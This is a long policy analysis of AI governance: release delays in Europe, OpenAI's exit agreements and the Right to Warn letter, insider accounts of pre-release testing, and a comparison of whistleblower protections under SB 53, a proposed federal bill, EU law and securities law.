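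Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on a general index of capabilities. The EU waited once, when Anthropic brought the Claude 3 Opus web app to Europe 71 days after its American launch in 2024. Software developers in the EU could use the model from the first day, so the delay affected ordinary users more than businesses building on it.

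The researchers found 68 delays or missing releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. The UK's law is similar, but European authorities enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied.

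The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The Claude 3 Opus delay ended before the law took effect in August 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them during that time. The four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in Europe in the first five months of 2026, even though those rules already applied. The study suggested that American national security restrictions might now be the greater barrier, citing the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

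These attributions depend heavily on what companies chose to say. A company that isn't ready to launch in 27 countries may find it convenient to blame regulators, and one worried about a legal investigation may say nothing. The comparison with the United States also misses any delay that affects every country equally. If OpenAI postponed a worldwide launch by a week to finish its report for the AI Office, the study would record no delay.

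The Code lets developers submit the full model report up to 15 business days late, which reduces the pressure to postpone a launch. Releases after 2 August 2026, when developers first risked a fine for missing a legal duty, will make it clearer whether this is enough.

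## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Regulators in California and Brussels depend largely on what AI companies tell them. Employees are another source of information about what happens before a release, but for years people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. In some cases that equity was worth millions of dollars. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the arrangement on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew most of it within a week.

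### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI's exit agreements included a non-disparagement clause that permanently barred people who signed from criticizing the company. The agreements also barred them from disclosing the clause and threatened their equity. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote on X that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

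Equity, a stake in the company, often made up most of an OpenAI employee's expected pay. Employees earn it gradually, and they tend to think of the part they have already earned, called "vested" equity, as theirs. OpenAI told departing employees in their separation letter that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also included a promise not to criticize the company.

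People often had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

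One departing employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the exit agreement. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him he could not take part in future tender offers. OpenAI is private, so its staff cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

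### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. He had two options:

| | If he signed | If he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equity worth $1.7 million | He kept it | He could lose it after 60 days, or be unable to sell it |
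| Criticizing OpenAI | Never | Free to do so |
| Explaining his silence | Not allowed | No need |
| Revealing confidential information | Not allowed | Still not allowed |

Kokotajlo had accepted a duty of confidentiality when he joined OpenAI, and it continued after he left. Refusing to sign the exit agreement therefore kept him free to express an opinion about the company, but gave him no right to publish what he knew about its models. His refusal put $1.7 million at risk, and he was prepared to lose all of it. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed.

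Understandably, most people signed to keep the money. One more critical post by a former employee might have changed very little, while its author could have lost a great deal of money. But because so many people signed, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because the agreement required it. The secrecy clause made this worse, since most outsiders didn't know about the restriction.

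### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

Sam Altman apologised the day after the first Vox article. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

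Piper then obtained the documents. Kwon's signature was on a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement, in one case as late as 29 April 2024. If Kwon's rough date was right, OpenAI was still using the terms after his team had noticed the problem. Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity on 10 April 2023. Those documents gave OpenAI several ways to cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale. When Piper asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

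Altman's explanation is possible, because chief executives sign a lot of long legal papers, and a signature proves only that the signer had the chance to read the document. But he would have to have missed unusual terms about something his staff cared about a great deal. Kwon is harder to excuse, because the sentence above his signature was short and clear.

The accusation came up again in April 2025, when 12 former employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit terms and how involved he was in them. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that OpenAI did not comment directly on this. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but much of his savings was still in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose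 money if the lawsuit succeeded. This makes a selfish motive less likely, but Altman's signature is still better evidence than Markov's opinion of him.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clause or a separate clause on soliciting its staff, as NBC Los Angeles reported. OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

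OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement agreements in which it had also promised not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the company as releasing "a majority" of past employees. An agreement that binds both sides is fairer, but senior employees were the most likely to have negotiated one, and they may have known the most.

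OpenAI's promises about tender offers were also vaguer. A spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that the company did not expect this to change. This reassured people who had joined a competitor more than those who had refused to sign or planned to criticize OpenAI, because the company could still decide who could sell.

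### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models and have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated. Legislators later wrote bills to fill this gap. In the meantime, the signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

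1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
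4. It will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the letter's first principle. The fourth was by far the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, supported the spirit of the letter but thought this principle would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He worried that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, which would make safety work harder.

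Achiam's objection was good, but the signatories had partly anticipated it. They accepted that employees should not release more confidential information than necessary, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. A company could therefore reduce the risk of leaks by setting up the channel described in the second principle. Until then, employees would be free to go public immediately, and the letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

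OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. She also said employees could already use an anonymous integrity hotline. The second principle also calls for a route to regulators and an independent body, so a hotline run for the company does not meet it.

Some readers thought the campaign offered few facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the New York Times, about a Microsoft test, and that Microsoft denied it. It suggested that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain why the charges seemed so thin. This is plausible because OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses but not its claim to confidentiality. But at least one signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, wrote that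 he had signed to support the principle and had nothing in particular to warn about.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers who had already filed a formal complaint asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that they wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published by the law firm KKC, called the contracts illegal, but that was an allegation and not a finding.

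The dispute in May concerned the right to criticize OpenAI on social media. Losing that right is a serious restriction, but the complaint concerned employees' ability to talk to a government agency, and a company that prevents this may be breaking the law. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit process. The public could not read that policy at the time.

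Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the matter on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations into OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. If employees had to ask permission, the company could learn who was about to report it. The SEC does not appear to have announced any result from the complaint.

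### What insiders revealed about earlier releases

Between 2024 and 2026, former directors and employees described three episodes in which OpenAI or Microsoft had handled a release in ways the public had not known about.

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment, but Altman said that week that he disagreed with her recollection. He argued that the company had discussed its release plans with the board and had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key preview of a kind of model that was already available.

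Toner repeated her account under oath. In May 2026 jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched a recording in which she testified that she was used to the board not being informed about things, according to the Daily Journal. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive in 2023, said in recorded testimony that he had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. That fits Toner's general complaint about Altman but does not confirm her account of the launch. Toner had voted to dismiss him, so she is not neutral. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the verdict does not settle what the board was told, because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Both sides could be partly right, because a board can discuss a general plan for releasing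 models without hearing the date of a particular launch.

The second episode concerns GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review powerful models before release. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4. He had heard that the safety board had not approved the tests. He said the safety board learned of them from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop a wider release.

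Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft later corrected this, telling the newspaper that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 that the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. The correction confirmed the main point of Kokotajlo's account, which he had heard second-hand.

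Others have since supported him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. He had also told them that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. At the 2026 trial, former employee Rosie Campbell testified that the model ran in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but wanted the company to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that the company's approach to safety was probably better than Musk's xAI's approach.

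In its public description of its safety policies, however, Microsoft said that certain levels of ability triggered a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment, and that it had used this process for GPT-4. A reader would naturally have assumed that the review came before ordinary people in India were using the model.

The third episode is the launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Grassley, citing the Washington Post, wrote that OpenAI's safety team had rushed through tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company had set itself. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had "squeezed" the process. Held said the company "didn't cut corners". Another representative acknowledged that the tests had taken only a week, but considered that tight but sufficient.

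These statements agree on the facts but differ on whether a week was enough. Outsiders could not judge that July, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's system card until 8 August, 87 days after the launch. Even a card published at launch might not have helped, since developers report test results in these documents but seldom mention how much time their staff had. Employees are often the only people who can say whether a deadline determined how much testing a model got.

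### Published policies for raising concerns

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The company promises not to retaliate against employees who report problems in good faith, offers them an anonymous hotline and confirms that they may go to government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading AI companies to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

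Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy published in October 2024, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the official in charge of it. Anthropic promised a way to take a report to its board if the report concerns that official. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, and never to require anyone to keep such a clause secret. These promises would rule out OpenAI's earlier combination of a non-disparagement clause and a requirement to keep it secret.

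Both companies' policies rely mainly on internal channels, with government agencies as the outside alternative. The letter's fourth principle would require companies to protect an employee who publishes confidential information after those channels fail, but neither company promised to do so.

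## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

A company can change its whistleblowing policy at any time, so employees considering reporting a danger also need to know what protection the law gives them. The Right to Warn letter points out that ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, which leaves a gap for reports of AI risks that are still legal.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use the attack on Hugging Face to illustrate the gap in whistleblower protection. If an OpenAI employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected that person from retaliation. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Federal laws for private-sector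 workers each cover a particular kind of wrongdoing, such as fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's law is broader.

In June 2025, 22 organisations wrote a letter supporting a new federal bill. They wrote that technology workers had often disclosed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

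### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53 added a chapter on AI whistleblowers to the state's labour code. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, would protect AI whistleblowers nationally but has not become law. American securities law also protects some whistleblowers, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

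| | SB 53 | Federal bill (proposed) | EU Directive | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | People who learn of a violation through their work, including contractors and former staff | Mainly employees of public companies and of their contractors |
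| What they can report | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a serious danger, or a security lapse | Violations of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Fraud against investors and violations of securities rules |
| Where they can report it | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues able to act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | The SEC, other federal agencies, Congress, managers |
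| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think the information true | Reasonable belief |
| Can a contract remove the right? | No | No, and employers cannot force arbitration first | No | No |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement and back pay, doubled for some people who report to the SEC |

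### Who can report, and about what

The employee rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cover the smallest group, limited to people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher plainly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training system or a lawyer who reviews system cards may not, even though either could easily learn of a problem. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing the group.

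Other employees are covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected violation of any law to a government agency. This includes violations of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an accountant who reports such a statement to an agency is protected. The general law does not protect an accountant who reports a danger that breaks no law.

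Sayidali and colleagues criticize SB 53 for protecting employees who warn of a danger only if that danger meets the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The criticism is fair for dangers that break no law, but covered employees can also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules. It would usually be much easier for them to show that a company left out a required result than that more than 50 people were at risk.

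The U.S. Senate bill would protect far more people. It would apply to nearly any business that pays someone to work, with no minimum revenue or computing power. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. Companies publish little about such lapses.

The bill's main weakness is its definition of an "AI violation", which includes a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by two organisations that support the bill, recommends that Congress delete that phrase. It warns that an employer could cite any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee had no protection. Gitau and colleagues also think whistleblowers would have to establish both the danger and the poor response.

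This second objection is somewhat overstated, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" there was a violation, even if there wasn't one. A bigger problem is that a tester who reports a danger on the day she finds it may do so before the company has had a chance to respond. If her manager fires her that afternoon, the company can argue that it had not yet failed to respond.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers the widest range of people, but it protects reports of violations, not of dangers in general. It counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a violation, which helps if a company follows the letter of the AI Act but hides something important from regulators. The Directive takes effect through national laws, so it is most useful to people who work in Europe. An employee in San Francisco could send a tip to the AI Office, but if she were fired for it, European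 law would be unlikely to get her reinstated.

Securities law covers an AI danger only if the company has misled investors about it or broken a securities rule. It has become more important because Anthropic is now publicly traded, so Sarbanes-Oxley covers its employees. Gitau and colleagues point out that in *Lawson v. FMR* the Supreme Court also applied Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a public company's contractors.

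Whistleblower protection can depend on how a law defines who is covered, as it did in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Grassley and another senator complained that the Labor Department's narrow reading of the law had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many failed because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the public company itself. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

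### Going public

SB 53, the federal bill and Sarbanes-Oxley do not protect an employee who goes straight to a journalist. The EU Directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on their report, usually within three months, or at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. Of the four sets of rules, the Directive comes closest to the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies not to punish employees who publish confidential information after other processes have failed.

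Gitau and colleagues want a similar exception in the federal bill, though not for classified information. They call it unprecedented in the United States, although American government employees already have some protection of this kind. In 2015, the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. Extending that protection to employees of private companies would still be a major change.

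### Contracts, proof and compensation

A contract can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce it. Under the federal bill, employees could not sign away their rights, but an employee who reads a threatening confidentiality agreement may not know that. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from entering into such a contract with the employees it covers, and requires them to tell those employees about their rights. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bans companies from trying to impede people who want to contact the agency, even if the attempt fails. The 2024 complaint about the agreements used by OpenAI, then a private company, asked the SEC to enforce rules of this kind.

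Employees also have to show that they lost their job because of their report. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish why she was fired.

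Under SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee in a dispute like this would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would presume retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her report, as another California law does, but the employer could still rebut the presumption. These protections would not help someone whose original complaint fell outside the law, and a concern about child safety might not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

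SB 53 can help whistleblowers sooner than the federal bill would. A judge who finds reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend it. The judge must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that employees can seek such orders in addition to remedies under existing laws. The federal bill has no specific provision for temporary orders, and an employee would generally have to give the Labor Department 180 days to decide before going to court.

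Double back pay may do little more than replace lost earnings for people who earn much of their pay in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay would come to between $479,000 and $624,000 for each year out of work, roughly what the engineer would have earned in the job. The bill does not mention equity, and courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee has yet to earn.

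The bill also does not mention immigration status. Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so those who lose their jobs may have to leave the country long before a court awards them anything.

### Progress in Congress

The bill has supporters in both parties. Its five original co-sponsors in the Senate included the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that a Republican and a Democrat would lead the House version. The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where it appears to remain. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists it as still in committee.

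In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. Congress does not appear to have enacted the protections by early December.

The contents page of a broader House proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), also lists a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The same draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees in California could gain federal protection but lose some of what SB 53 gives them. They might also have fewer violations to report, because companies that no longer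 had to publish transparency reports could not break the law by omitting information from them.

### Three employees and a missing result

To see how the rules would work in practice, suppose a large, publicly traded developer in California runs a test and finds that its new model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. In the system card, the company describes the biological risk as low and reports several reassuring tests, but omits this one. Three people notice the omission: the safety tester who ran the test, a sales engineer who saw the result in an internal presentation, and a self-employed virologist whom the company hired to grade the model's answers. Each reports it to the appropriate authority and soon loses their job or contract.

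| | Safety tester | Sales engineer | Virologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's employee rules | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| California's general law | Protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
| Federal bill, if it passes | Probably protected | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| US securities law | Possibly protected | Possibly protected | Doubtful |
| EU rules, if they worked in Europe | Possibly protected | Possibly protected | Possibly protected |

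SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The company could argue that a summary need not include every test, or that it had good reason to think this test was flawed. But the tester and the sales engineer need only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, not proof of one, and a card that calls the risk low while omitting such a result surely gives them that. So "illusion" is too harsh a word for the sales engineer's protection in this case. The virologist is much worse off, because both California laws protect only employees.

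In securities law, the answer depends on what the company told investors in the card. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone is not this kind of fraud, but a misleading half-truth can be. Reporting only the reassuring tests looks like a half-truth. The tester would also need to reasonably believe that the missing result was important to investors, perhaps because it could delay the release or lead to lawsuits. The virologist's protection is doubtful because he is self-employed, but he could still give the SEC a tip and might qualify for a reward.

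The European case is difficult because the AI Act does not require a public system card. If the company gave the AI Office the full result in confidence, leaving it out of the card may have been lawful. A sales engineer probably would not know what the confidential report contained. The law would protect her only if she had reasonable grounds to think that the company had also misled the regulator or broken another rule.

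Suppose the missing result shows that the model often encourages delusions in people with mental illness. This could harm many users, but it probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so that law would not require the company to report it. The tester and the sales engineer would lose their protection in California unless they could reasonably point to another law, such as the ban on misleading consumers. The federal bill would help them most here, because it covers serious dangers to public health even if they are not illegal.

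### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Laws like these may make little difference if people stay silent for other reasons. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what encouraged and discouraged whistleblowers in other fields. They randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. For each case, Beri spent about 90 to 180 minutes recording 58 pieces of information from interviews, news reports and academic work.

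Many results are ranges because the sources did not always contain an answer. The lower figure counts only the clear cases, and the higher figure also includes the unknown ones.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
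| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

Whistleblowers often had more than one motive, so someone with a grudge could also have a moral concern. A grudge is also a poor reason to ignore a report, because the person may still be right. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This suggests that many people try internal channels first and go outside when those fail, although some of the 30 never used them. At least 40% had to overcome doubts that anyone would act on their report, and legal protection from retaliation does not address those doubts.

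Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower succeeded in reporting wrongdoing. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so 13% is probably far too low for whistleblowers in general. The retaliation rate could be too high, because a dramatic dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, or too low, because the sample omits people whose employers intimidated them into silence. The sample also cannot show what makes people come forward, because it has no comparable group who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet.

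Even without these problems, a sample of 30 would give the estimated rate of retaliation a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The study is good evidence that whistleblowers can suffer serious harm for speaking up, but not of how often this would happen to employees at AI companies.

### Rewards, anonymity and advice

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated government office for AI whistleblowers that would pay for useful tips. Their proposal is based on the SEC's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. That programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Only 27% of the 30 whistleblowers had a financial motive, but few of the 30 could have earned a reward. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

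Some critics worry that paying whistleblowers would weaken their moral motives, and experiments on this have produced mixed results. Another worry is that whistleblowers and companies might collude to break the law and collect the reward. Beri and Baker propose keeping the reward smaller than the penalty, so that colluders would always lose money overall.

Rewards would not work well under SB 53 as it stands. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so even at the SEC's top rate of 30%, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 for one violation. The median Anthropic engineer earns more than that in seven months and might risk a whole career by reporting. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage unless the penalties are large enough. But even 90% of $1 million would be a modest sum for a senior researcher with valuable equity, so California would have to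 raise the penalties before rewards could work well. The EU can impose much larger fines, but the Directive does not provide for rewards.

Anonymity may be especially valuable to employees who want to keep their jobs. SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. The company must also share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint. The channel does not guarantee anonymity, because if only four people saw a test result, the company can probably guess who reported it. Beri and Baker want people to be able to send tips to the government through a lawyer or a secure website, which would give them more distance from their employer.

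Advice is the most neglected of the three. The case of the missing virus test shows how hard it can be for an employee to know which law applies, and Beri and Baker had the impression that many whistleblowers made these decisions under severe stress. They suggest that the government office could help people judge whether they have reasonable cause to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, already lets insiders ask independent experts technical questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An insider who learns this way that a result was less alarming than it looked can drop the matter without having accused anyone.

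### The case for narrower protection

Companies have legitimate trade secrets, and the people who know most about a model's dangers often know the most valuable of those secrets. Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has protected people who give a secret to the government or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly protect someone who reveals a secret to report a danger that breaks no law. The federal bill might not fill this gap, because it protects only "lawful" acts, and a company could argue that handing over its trade secrets was unlawful.

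A leak can also be dangerous. Evidence that a model can help someone make a virus may include the instructions, and a report about poor security may show a thief how to get in. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law. It also tells officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing a report to another part of government. A whistleblower office would be an attractive target for spies, so Beri and Baker recommend that it protect its systems against them.

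The best argument for SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee is the risk of mistaken reports. A sales engineer who saw one slide about a test may not know that the test was faulty, while the person who ran it probably would. A mistaken report takes up the time of the people responsible for safety, who have to investigate it. It could also make colleagues less willing to share information, as the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam warned about the Right to Warn letter.

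Regulators already receive many unhelpful tips. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals, and rewarded 47 people. Tips that earned no reward were not necessarily false, since a true tip may not lead to a large penalty. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do serious harm only when they succeed, because companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect a penalty either way. An office with enough staff can prevent false tips from succeeding, but critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sorting its tips.

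These objections apply much more strongly to public disclosure than to confidential reports to a regulator. A company cannot take back a secret once a newspaper has published it, but a regulator can check a mistaken report and dismiss it. The risk of publication is a good reason to limit who can receive confidential information, but it does little to justify protecting the safety tester and not the virologist when both report the same missing result to the same official.

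## Outside evaluators and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

METR is the non-profit that helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. AI companies let its staff see non-public material, such as unreleased models and records of what agents did, and METR publishes as much as its agreement with the company allows. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine companies or force them to hand over documents. Its reports are useful only if the evaluators saw the evidence that mattered and the company did not edit their conclusions.

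Evaluators also need help from a company's employees. Those who spend a few days at OpenAI's offices don't know which logs exist or which test went wrong until an employee tells them. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR.

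### The White House accord

Two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI had promised to work with outside evaluators. On 29 September its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use from that day instead of "artificial intelligence".) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

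1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

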